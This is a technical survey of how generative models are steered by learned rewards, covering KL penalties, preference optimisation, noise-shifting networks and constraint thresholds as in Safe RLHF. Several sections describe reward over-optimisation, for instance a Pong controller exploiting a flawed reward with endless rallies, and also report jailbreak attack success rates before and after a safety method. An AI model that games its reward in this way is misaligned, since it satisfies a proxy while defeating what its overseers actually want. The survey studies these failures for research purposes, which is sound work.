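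The formula also shows how an error in the reward can dominate the output. Suppose the original generator writes a fourth melody, D, once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it. At β = 1, a score of 10 would raise D's share to only 1%, but a score of 20 would raise it to 99.6%. The penalty protects against errors up to a certain size, which depends on β and on how rare the overrated output was in the original generator.

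### How the penalty differs from the realism constraint

The divergence penalty and the realism constraint both discourage a program from producing high-scoring nonsense. The realism critic scores latent vectors one at a time, so Engel and colleagues needed a separate distance penalty to preserve variety. The divergence penalty compares everything the steered generator produces with everything the original produced, so it already discourages collapse to one output, as shown by the example of the generator that always writes C.

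However, the penalty also preserves the original generator's faults. If many of its outputs are strange, continuing to produce them does not increase the divergence, and only low scores make them rarer. For the 2017 face generator, a penalty for diverging from the standard distribution would even have opposed the repair. The encodings of real faces lay at least 586 nats from that distribution, so an actor that moved random vectors onto them would have been penalized for the full divergence. Diffusion models, by contrast, start from the noise distribution that their training assumes, so staying close to it helps keep their outputs realistic.

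### From melodies to chatbots

One early use of the penalty was in music. Two years before the sketch experiment, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict each note from the notes before it. The network was prone to repetition, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. Jaques and colleagues turned rules from a composition textbook into a reward, including staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating short motifs. They then trained a copy of the network to maximise

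$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where p is the original network and q the new one. This is J divided by β, with c in place of β.

The researchers compared three training algorithms. The two best almost eliminated the excessive repetition and raised the share of notes in motifs from 5.9% to about 75%. The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone, and it lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The original network assigned this network's typical note a probability of 0.026, about what picking at random from the 38 possible events would give.

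In 192 comparisons, online raters liked melodies from all three algorithms significantly better than the original network's. One of the two favourites only added the original network's log-probability to the reward, and raters liked it about as much as the best version that used the full penalty. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping the original network in the objective, but weak evidence for the exact formula of the full penalty.

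Jaques and colleagues took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and cite work on it from 2007. Engel and colleagues cite *Sequence Tutor* as another way to constrain a generator. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), crediting it to *Sequence Tutor* and a later paper by Jaques on dialogue. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also cites both. In 2026, Liu and colleagues presented J as the common objective for training chatbots on human preferences, with p<sub>0</sub> usually a model already trained on examples of good answers.

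### Changing the generator's weights

Reinforcement learning can move a generator towards p\* using only scores. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update can change these probabilities. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) describes the same approach for diffusion models. Each denoising step counts as an action, the reward model scores only the finished output, and training reinforces all the steps that led to a high-scoring output.

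If the reward and the generator are both differentiable, training can instead pass the gradient of the score back through the generator to its weights. The gradient shows how to change an output to improve it, which the score alone doesn't. Computing gradients through the whole sampling process takes a lot of computation and memory, however. The method also doesn't work directly on melodies made of discrete notes, for the same reason that Engel and colleagues needed a critic.

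Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model. It uses the expression for r(x) above. When the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another, the term β log Z cancels, leaving

$$P[x^+ \succ x^-] = \text{logistic}\left(\beta\log\frac{p(x^+)}{p_0(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p(x^-)}{p_0(x^-)}\right).$$

Everything in this formula comes from the two generators, so training can fit p to the comparisons directly. Suppose β = 1 and the new generator makes the melody she preferred twice as likely as before and the melody she rejected half as likely. The difference inside the brackets is then log 4, so the formula gives her choice a probability of 80%.

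The method suits language models, which can calculate the probability of any text. Diffusion models can't easily calculate the probability of an output, so they need approximations. In its basic form, the method trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it collects none on the outputs that the new generator starts to produce.

None of the three methods adds computation per output after training. But each user needs her own training run and modified weights, and the musician would need another run each time her answers changed the reward.

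### Steering at the moment of use

Guidance leaves the weights alone and changes the denoising steps. At each step, a diffusion model estimates which direction leads towards realistic data. For the reweighted target, the correct direction is

$$\nabla\log p_0(x_t) + \nabla\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the partly denoised output and x the finished one. The first term is the model's usual estimate. The second requires predicting the final score from an unfinished output, which is much like the latent critic's task. In practice this prediction is approximate, and the program has to calculate its slope at every step.

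The simplest option is to draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest score. This needs no training beyond the reward model, but it takes N runs of the generator for each output. It is also hard to over-optimize the score this way, because the divergence from the original generator is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or 2.5 for N = 32. The overrated melody D, which the generator produces one time in a million, would almost never appear among 32 draws, although it gets most of the probability in the reweighted distribution when its score is 20.

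A program can also search for better initial noise. When the denoising steps involve no further randomness, the initial noise determines the whole output, so it can serve as a latent vector. Shin and colleagues use the fact that, in this case, if we multiply the probability of each noise vector by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the score of the output it leads to, the unchanged generator produces exactly the target distribution p\*. In the example with three melodies, 60% of noise vectors lead to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. Reweighting the noise with β = 1 changes these shares to 28%, 38% and 34%.

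*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) notes that the simplest search looks for the highest score anywhere in the noise space. This is risky because the generator has only learned to handle typical noise, so most methods add a penalty or keep the noise vector's length fixed. Some methods follow the reward's gradient, while others try small random changes and move towards those that score well. Both kinds have to repeat the search for every output.

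| Method | Training for each new reward | Extra work for each output | Needs the reward's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Generator or an add-on to it | None | No |
| Gradients through the reward | Generator or an add-on to it | None | Yes |
| Direct preference optimization | Generator, directly from comparisons | None | No reward model |
| Guidance | Sometimes a predictor for unfinished outputs | A slope at each step | Usually |
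| Search of the initial noise | None | Tens to hundreds of generator runs | Depends on the method |
| Best of N | None | N − 1 more generator runs | No |
| Learned noise shift | A network that moves the noise | One pass or a few through that network | Depends on the method |

### Learning to shift the noise

The last method in the table is the closest current counterpart to Engel and colleagues' actor. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a network f that reads a noise vector z and adds a correction to it. The generator g stays fixed, and f minimises

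$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 - r\big(g(z+f(z))\big)\right].$$

Like the 2017 actor, the network learns to make one move towards a higher score, with a penalty on how far it moves. It has no separate critic, because training backpropagates the reward's gradient through the generator. The researchers built the network by adding a small set of trainable weights to the generator's frozen network, so it starts with the generator's knowledge of images and text prompts.

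The squared distance approximates the divergence between the shifted noise and the original noise. Eyring and colleagues prove that the approximation is good if nearby vectors receive nearly the same correction. Otherwise, it can fail badly. If the network moved every vector to a single point, all variety would be lost and the true divergence would be infinite, but the squared distance would stay finite. They start training with a correction of zero, where the approximation is exact.

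Shin and colleagues trained a different kind of network for the same purpose, using scores alone. Both groups worked with fast generators that need only one to five steps, and compared the learned shift with searching afresh for each output:

| Task | Source | Unsteered | Learned shift | Best of N | Noise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images matching a prompt (SD-Turbo) | Eyring and colleagues | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
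| Images matching a prompt (SANA-Sprint) | Eyring and colleagues | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| Attractive images (SD-Turbo) | Shin and colleagues | 6.09 (0.06 s) | 6.46 (0.15 s) | 6.57 (2.5 s) | 6.52 (2.4 s) |
| Text on a given topic (ELF) | Shin and colleagues | 0.14 (0.03 s) | 0.94 (0.07 s) | 0.96 (5.9 s) | 0.54 (38 s) |
| Varied protein structures | Shin and colleagues | −0.85 (0.07 s) | 0.81 (0.15 s) | −0.29 (18 s) | −0.73 (23 s) |

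Higher scores are better in every row. The first two rows use GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, and was not part of the reward. The other three rows use the reward itself. For images, the learned shift gives between half and four-fifths of the best search's improvement in a small fraction of the time. For proteins, it does far better than either search.

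The method also extends to language. Unlike most language models, ELF turns noise into a whole text in four steps, so a learned shift works on it, even though the reward comes from another model that scores the finished text and provides no gradient.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) also uses only scores. A network predicts a correction to each starting vector, and the method tries several random variations of that correction. Training then makes the variations that scored above the group's average more likely. Kim and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most a multiple of the squared correction, which is a firmer guarantee than an approximation. With the image generator SDXL-Turbo, their method raised all three tested rewards more than Noise Hypernetworks did.

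A correction network given only the prompt improved a little and then stalled, while one also given the starting noise vector kept improving. This is evidence against using one fixed direction for every output, as older latent-space methods do with their attribute vectors.

In their protein experiment, the reward measured whether a real protein could fold into the generated shape, and each score required several runs of other large models. A search used 480 scores per protein and produced usable shapes 28% of the time. The learned correction was trained on about 36,000 scores, then produced usable shapes 31% of the time with no further scoring. Training therefore requires fewer scores than the search when generating more than about 75 proteins.

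Listening to 36,000 melodies would take the musician 320 hours, so a reward model fitted to her comparisons would have to supply the scores, as in the 2017 proposal. These three studies show that the actor's role carries over to newer generators when a good reward already exists, but none of them tested music or used a reward learned from one person's answers.

### When the score rises and the output gets worse

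A learned reward is accurate only near the outputs that people have judged, and steering moves the generator away from those outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed this effect in 2017 by fitting the reward only to comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, the controller sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies.

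This test used the error-free synthetic answers, so the failure came from the choice of clips to compare. Early clips show unskilled play, and the reward learned from them captured only part of what the game rewards.

Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this, but the resulting reward may only work for the controller that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new controllers from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the first controller trained between rounds of comparisons, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. When the first controller trained longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new controllers performed worse.

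McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the comparisons caused this effect. When the first controller trained for longer, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model had little data on how a robot gets from bad running to good. A new controller begins with bad running, where the reward was unreliable. The effect did not appear in their simpler environments, but it would still be a concern for the musician if she replaced her generator or retrained her actor from the beginning. Her later comparisons would mostly be between melodies she already liked, so she should keep comparing some random ones.

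Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how over-optimisation develops in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human. It supplied the comparisons for training smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised a language model against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the large model's score followed

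$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best of } N, \qquad d\,(a - b\log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with different values of a and b for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the distance the generator can move before it gets worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results. The language models were small by today's standards and the "human" was another network, so the shape of these curves is more useful than their numbers.

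McKinney and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues of a language assistant, in which the higher the reward model rated two answers, the less accurately it predicted which one people would choose. Steering pushes the generator towards these highly rated answers.

### Recent measurements

The newest results show that training a fast image generator on a reward can easily damage it. Eyring and colleagues first used a deliberately simple reward that measured how red an image was. Training the generator's weights on this reward made the images redder, but they stopped looking natural. Using a noise network instead also made the images redder, with little loss in a separate measure of quality.

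They then used a mixture of models of human preference and of how well an image fits its prompt, and measured the results with GenEval:

| Sampling steps | Unsteered | Weights trained on the reward | Noise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The same reward made the generator worse in one case and better in the other. We cannot tell why from this comparison, because the noise network has two protections: it leaves the generator unchanged and penalises the shift in the noise. A divergence penalty on the outputs is hard to calculate for generators this fast. Penalising the noise avoids that problem, because passing two noise distributions through the same fixed generator cannot increase the divergence between them.

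Shin and colleagues found similar damage in three kinds of generator when they trained the weights by reinforcement learning. For images generated in four steps, the target score rose, but variety and a separate quality score fell substantially. Texts moved only slightly towards the chosen topic and became repetitive. The repetition made them easier for another language model to predict. Predictability is normally taken as a sign of fluency, so on that measure alone the change would have looked like an improvement. For proteins, one method left no usable structures. Its developers had designed it for generators with many steps, so these failures don't mean that reinforcement learning always ruins a generator.

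Shifting the noise avoided most of this damage, but only according to automatic measures, some of which were themselves models of human preference. A frozen generator can still produce outputs that the reward overrates, and a noise network can learn to find them. Shin and colleagues also point out that steering towards p\* cannot discover good outputs that the original generator never produces.

### What the defences have achieved

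Fresh comparisons have the most direct evidence, because the endless Pong rallies appeared when Christiano and colleagues trained without them. In the full method, they asked most of their questions early and then gradually slowed down, asking about half as often once training had run twice as long. The musician could likewise save part of her hour for melodies that the actor has already moved. Fresh answers don't guarantee improvement, though. In Lampinen and colleagues' second round, some true scores fell even though the scoring network had received new images.

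Ensembles help when the reward models make different mistakes. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the controller earned reward for staying in one of them. The first controller rarely visited the other room, so single reward models sometimes gave it high scores by accident, and many new controllers trained on them earned almost nothing. Averaging five models evened out these errors, and every new controller did at least as well as the original. This result comes from one toy environment, and the 2017 experiments can't confirm it because when Christiano and colleagues removed the ensemble, they also stopped choosing questions by the models' disagreement. An ensemble also can't correct an error that all its members share, such as a preference for loud melodies learned because those melodies happened to win every early comparison.

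The penalty kept the melodies in *Sequence Tutor* close to real music, but it worked less well when Jaques and colleagues trained a network to design drug molecules. The network could score well by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added rules against both. Even then, it tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The penalty did little to prevent this because carbon was already very common in the original network's output. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty gave no measurable improvement over training without it and stopping at the same divergence from the original model.

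Early stopping is the easiest defence, but it needs a measure of quality that the generator is not being trained to raise. The musician could use her own judgement. After each round, she could compare melodies from the new actor with melodies from the previous one, and go back to the previous actor if the new melodies win fewer than half the comparisons. Twenty comparisons take 21 minutes. If she really prefers the new melodies only 40% of the time, they still have about a one in four chance of winning at least half of the twenty, in which case she would keep an actor that has got worse.

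## Why comparisons alone do not fix a constraint

If the musician compares each new actor's melodies with the previous actor's, she learns whether the melodies are improving, but not whether any of them are good enough to use, however many comparisons she makes.

Suppose the reward model's fitted scores for melodies A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the person comparing them chooses B over A 73% of the time, C over B 88% and C over A 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so scores of 10, 11 and 13 give the same probabilities and fit her answers equally well. If she would use only melodies that score at least 5, she would use none of them under the first scores and all of them under the second.

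A fitted reward model still assigns specific scores, but the training procedure determines which score is zero. For example, if the system shifts the scores so that their average is zero, "above zero" only means "better than average", and roughly half the melodies pass, although she might use only one in twenty.

For the musician, the only missing number is the threshold b at which a melody becomes acceptable. For a language model, one such threshold may be missing for every prompt. If people only compare two answers to the same prompt, a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted comparison. An answer that scores 3 could then be acceptable for one prompt and unacceptable for another.

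### When one quality makes up for another

Adding qualities together causes a different problem, because a high number for one can make up for a failure in another. Suppose a melody's score is the sum of one number for rhythm and one for how easy it is to sing, and the musician needs both to be at least zero. A melody at (5, −1) scores 4 and one at (1, 1) scores 2. The model predicts an 88% chance that she prefers the first melody, even though she can't sing it.

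If she keeps choosing the melody she can sing, fitting will raise the weight on singing. Once that weight is more than twice the weight on rhythm, (1, 1) wins. But to beat (9, −1), it needs a singing weight more than four times the rhythm weight. A heavy weight also rewards ease of singing that she doesn't need. At four times the rhythm weight, a melody at (0, 3) scores 12 and beats one at (5, 1), which scores 9, even though she can sing both and the one at (5, 1) has a much better rhythm.

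Two separate critics avoid this if each returns a probability, as Engel and colleagues' critics did. The actor then maximises

$$\log\,\text{logistic}(q_1)+\log\,\text{logistic}(q_2),$$

where q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are the two qualities. The melody at (1, 1) gets −0.63 and the one at (5, −1) gets −1.32. Improving the rhythm further hardly helps, because the first term can never rise above zero. Even (100, −1) gets −1.31 and loses. This only works if zero marks the threshold for each quality, so the critics need the very information that comparisons leave out.

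A single score can imitate this by subtracting a penalty only when a melody breaks the condition:

$$q_1-\lambda\max(0,-q_2).$$

With λ = 10, the melody at (5, −1) scores −5 and loses to the one at (1, 1), which scores 1. A large enough penalty gives the same winner as a strict condition, as long as the rhythm score stays within a known range and violations are not tiny. The penalty with λ = 10 fails when an actor finds a melody at (12, −1), which scores 2, or one at (5, −0.1), which scores 4, because either would beat the melody at (1, 1).

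A penalty can also fail when the task changes. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a simulated car that should hold a certain speed without getting too close to other cars. They encode the driving rules once as penalties and once as constraints, then reuse both unchanged. When the new task is to pull over to the side of the road, the penalties are so strong that the car never does. When three vehicles block the road, the penalties are too weak, and the car tries to drive between them to keep up its speed. With constraints, the car pulls over in the first case and stops in the second.

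A system with a threshold can also report that it has found nothing acceptable, whereas a system that only maximises a score returns the highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate is unacceptable.

Even so, the musician may be better off with one score, because one score and one threshold can represent any yes-or-no condition. If the score is the smaller of the two qualities instead of their sum, a threshold of zero requires both to be at least zero, and a neural network can learn such a score from comparisons. To train separate critics, she would have to judge each quality separately, and she can't name the qualities. Splitting 56 comparisons between two critics would also leave each with only 28.

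Some conditions really are negotiable, too. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, had in mind a factory operator who marks one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a robot's map. The operator may accept a violation if it saves enough time. Their system shows the operator alternative paths and learns a price for each condition from the choices. The cost of a path is

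$$C(P)=\phi\cdot w+t,$$

where φ counts how many segments of the path break each condition, w holds the prices in seconds and t is the travel time. Suppose one path takes 40 seconds and crosses one restricted segment, while another takes 60 seconds and avoids it. An operator who chooses the shorter path values the restriction at less than 20 seconds.

Because a second is a fixed unit, these comparisons reveal how long a detour the operator would accept to avoid breaking each condition. Wilde and colleagues allow for mistakes in the operator's answers, and prove that the method eventually finds the best path if those answers fit its formula for scoring paths more often than not. However, the method does not produce a threshold, since the robot will break any condition if obeying it requires a long enough detour. The musician could similarly measure a fault in minutes of editing, but she would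 have to name the fault first.

### Yes-or-no labels beside the comparisons

The most direct way to find the threshold is to ask annotators about it. Dai, Pan and colleagues did this in *Safe RLHF* (2023) for a chatbot that should be helpful but must not be harmful. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

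Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the comparisons of helpfulness. From the other answers, they trained a cost model C, which returns a higher number for a more harmful answer. For a pair in which y<sup>+</sup> is the more harmful answer, its loss is

$$-\log\text{logistic}\big(C(y^+)-C(y^-)\big)-\log\text{logistic}\big(s^+C(y^+)\big)-\log\text{logistic}\big(s^-C(y^-)\big),$$

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues explain these terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. Nobody has to write that answer, because the label already shows which side of it a real answer falls on.

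The same terms solve the musician's problem, with s = +1 for a melody she would use. Suppose she would use B and C but not A. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 3, the three labels add 1.05 to the loss. If they score 10, 11 and 13, the labels add 10.0. The shift that minimizes this loss gives scores of −0.36, 0.64 and 2.64, which puts the threshold between A and B and keeps every gap the same.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that. They settled for a condition on the average:

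$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0,$$

where R is the helpfulness score and d sets how strict the condition is. Training turns this into a single objective, R minus λ times the cost. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm that rises while the model breaks the condition and falls once it meets it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as well as text, gives the update as

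$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k J_C,$$

where α is a step size and J<sub>C</sub> measures how far the average cost exceeds its limit. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.82.

After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the chatbot's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. People also rated the new model more helpful. This is strong evidence that the whole procedure works, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to the cost model, because from the second round onwards researchers also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

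Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the crowdworkers' judgments. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled on the adjustable multiplier.

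Labels without comparisons also did worse. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain classifier of safe and unsafe answers, harmlessness improved much less. This is probably because comparisons show which of two harmful answers is worse, so the model can be trained toward the less harmful one even when neither is acceptable.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the questions easier to answer. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. The helpfulness comparisons could not have replaced the safety labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), whose labelling method Dai and colleagues followed, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether people had labelled it safe.

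### What an average constraint allows

A condition on the average cost again allows compensation, this time between outputs. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the condition holds, but one answer in ten is clearly harmful. The musician would occasionally get a terrible melody among safe ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a related objection, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average condition. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The 2026 paper also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which trains on the data directly without reinforcement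 learning. All of these methods change the model's weights. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model frozen and applies the balance between reward and cost while the model writes, which is closer to what the musician needs.

A guarantee about a learned cost also depends on how well the cost model predicts people's labels. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Suppose the musician had a critic that correctly classified 86% of the melodies she would use and 86% of those she wouldn't. If she would use 5% of melodies drawn at random, she would still use only 24% of those the critic accepted.

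### A reference melody, or "neither"

The borderline output can also be real. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) writes safety labels as preferences relative to a reference answer and counts an answer as safe if its cost is at most zero. The musician could choose a melody x<sub>0</sub> that she would only just use, and compare new melodies with it. The chance that she prefers a new melody x is then

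$$\text{logistic}\big(r(x)-r(x_0)\big),$$

and the threshold is r(x<sub>0</sub>). This keeps every question a comparison, and after a few rounds she would know the reference well enough not to replay it. Her difficulty would be finding a borderline melody at the start. If the one she picks is better than her real minimum, the system will reject melodies she would have used.

She could also say with each ordinary comparison whether she would use both melodies, only the better one, or neither. She would then have six possible answers instead of two, so each answer could carry up to 2.6 bits of information instead of one. The extra answer takes little time because she has already listened to both melodies. An hour of comparisons would yield about 56 preferences and nearly 112 yes-or-no labels.

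*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer version of this question, in which a person ranks several items and marks the last acceptable one. The answer gives both an order and a threshold. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues' main task was to learn which words have positive connotations. They simulated the answers from human ratings of words, and timed real people answering the same kinds of question.

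| Question | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 s | 95 min |
| Pick and label one word out of four | 468 | 6.5 s | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark the threshold | 191 | 17.3 s | 55 min |

Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but total time by only about 42%, and picking one word took slightly less time overall. In a second task, predicting which landscape photographs people find attractive, labels alone did not reach 65% accuracy within 2,000 answers. Adding selections or rankings made it possible to reach that accuracy with between about 400 and 900 answers.

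The saving could be larger for melodies. Reading a word takes almost no time, so most of the 17.3 seconds was spent ranking. But the musician spends most of her time listening, which she has to do whether she gives a label, a ranking or both.

### Groups with margins

Sorting examples into groups is another way to show where acceptable outputs begin. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses groups such as good, bad and very bad. Every example in a better group counts as preferred to every example in a worse one. If the musician sorted 15 melodies into five she would use and ten she wouldn't, those 15 decisions would give the system 50 comparisons.

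Papadimitriou and Brown object that the Bradley–Terry model treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. They add a margin m for each pair of groups:

$$P[i\succ j]=\text{logistic}(R_i-R_j-m),$$

where R is an example's average reward per step, multiplied by a constant for the person's consistency. With a gap of 3 and no margin, the model predicts the preference with 95% probability. With a margin of 2, the probability drops to 73%, so fitting widens the gap to make the answer likely again. The person doesn't choose m directly. She says, for instance, that the difference between bad and very bad is four times the difference between good and bad, and the system searches for margins that reproduce this ratio.

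The PBICRL algorithm assumes that part of the reward is known and that broken constraints subtract from it. For each feature of a situation, it learns a penalty and a yes-or-no variable for whether the feature is a constraint. At each step it changes one of these values at random. It keeps the change if the new values explain the groups better, and sometimes even if they don't, so that it can explore other explanations.

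In a simple navigation task with 60 examples in each of three groups, PBICRL identified the two forbidden regions. An older method without the yes-or-no variables also penalized features that were not constraints. Adding margins brought the estimated penalty for the worse region closer to its true value.

One experiment used two simulated running robots to test whether PBICRL could locate a boundary. One robot lost reward beyond position 8 and the other beyond position 10. PBICRL's mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, while those of a competing method, Inverse Constraint Learning, were 69.7 and 103.4. The gap exaggerates the advantage of the algorithm itself, because PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad examples, while Inverse Constraint Learning received 200 good ones. It does show how much labelled bad examples help in finding a boundary, and the musician has plenty of them.

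### Searching with an unknown feasible region

The same problem comes up when engineers tune a machine by comparing test runs. A comparison-based search can treat an unusable setting as one that loses to every usable setting, but it then has to test unusable settings repeatedly to learn where they lie. In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) also ask after each test whether the setting was feasible and whether the result was satisfactory.

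The system estimates the chance that an untested setting x is feasible by averaging earlier answers, with much more weight on nearby settings:

$$\hat G(x)=\sum_i \nu_i(x)\,G_i,$$

where G<sub>i</sub> is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the weights ν<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. If three tested settings have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the answers were yes, no and yes, the estimate is 0.7. It estimates the chance of a satisfactory result, Ŝ(x), in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that this simple average worked better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in their tests.

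The next setting to try is the one that minimises

$$\frac{\hat f(x)}{\Delta\hat F}-\delta_E z(x)+\delta_G\big(1-\hat G(x)\big)+\delta_S\big(1-\hat S(x)\big).$$

Here f̂ is a score learned from the comparisons, with lower values for better settings, and ΔF̂ is its range so far. The term z is larger in unexplored areas, and the δs are weights. The labels act only as penalties in this formula, so an attractive setting can still be chosen for testing even if it is unlikely to be feasible. This does little harm when a bad test, such as a bad melody, only wastes some time.

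Zhu and colleagues report near-optimal results after few tests in three numerical benchmarks and in tuning a controller for automated driving. The later *GLISp-r* (2022) found that C-GLISp often converged more slowly than the original search, which uses no labels, although it was as robust as the new method. That comparison was about how the searches explore, so it isn't evidence against asking for labels.

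### Several thresholds inside a language model

The newest work learns many conditions at once. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, read the numbers inside a trained language model as it processes a text, convert them into a list of features f, and learn a set of linear conditions:

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Each condition has its own direction φ<sub>k</sub> and threshold ξ<sub>k</sub>. A text counts as safe only if it meets all of them, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another. Together the conditions enclose a region with flat sides, which Chen and colleagues call a safety polytope.

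Training needs only a safe or unsafe label for each text. For a safe text, the loss adds

$$\max(0,\ \kappa+\phi_k\cdot f-\xi_k)$$

for every condition, where κ is a safety margin. With a threshold of 2 and a margin of 0.5, a safe text that measures 1.2 adds nothing, while one that measures 1.8 adds 0.3 because it is too close to the edge. An unsafe text has to break only one condition by the margin, and the algorithm chooses which one.

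When the language model's activations are about to leave the safe region, the program makes the smallest change that keeps them inside. The model's weights stay the same. This method closely resembles a latent constraint with a distance penalty, but it uses yes-or-no labels and acts at each word.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of attack that try to make a model produce harmful text:

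| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on a standard test of knowledge hardly changed. But Ministral's answers became incoherent under many attacks, so a low attack success rate does not always mean the model gave a good, safe answer.

The researchers also steered the models with ordinary neural-network classifiers. They distinguished safe from unsafe texts about as accurately as the polytope did, and on Llama2 one was more accurate (97.3% against 91.2%), but the classifiers protected the models less well. For the musician, this means that a critic's accuracy on melodies she has already labelled is a poor predictor of how well it will steer a model.

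Adding conditions improved accuracy up to a point. On human-labelled text, Ministral's accuracy rose from 76.8% with one condition to 82.5% with 40, so one linear score and one threshold were enough for most of the accuracy. Many of the extra conditions were rarely used during training. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on this framework, describes a term in the training loss that encourages more balanced use of the conditions.

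These methods do not all have the same kind of evidence behind them, because in several of the experiments no person answered any questions:

| Method | Information beyond plain comparisons | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Safe or unsafe labels | Crowdworkers |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe or unsafe labels, no comparisons | Human labels in some tests, success or failure of attacks in others |
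| Zhu and colleagues | Feasible and satisfactory labels | Formulas in the benchmarks, manual assessment in the driving task |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Last acceptable item in a ranking | Simulated from human ratings |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | Groups and relative margins | Simulated |
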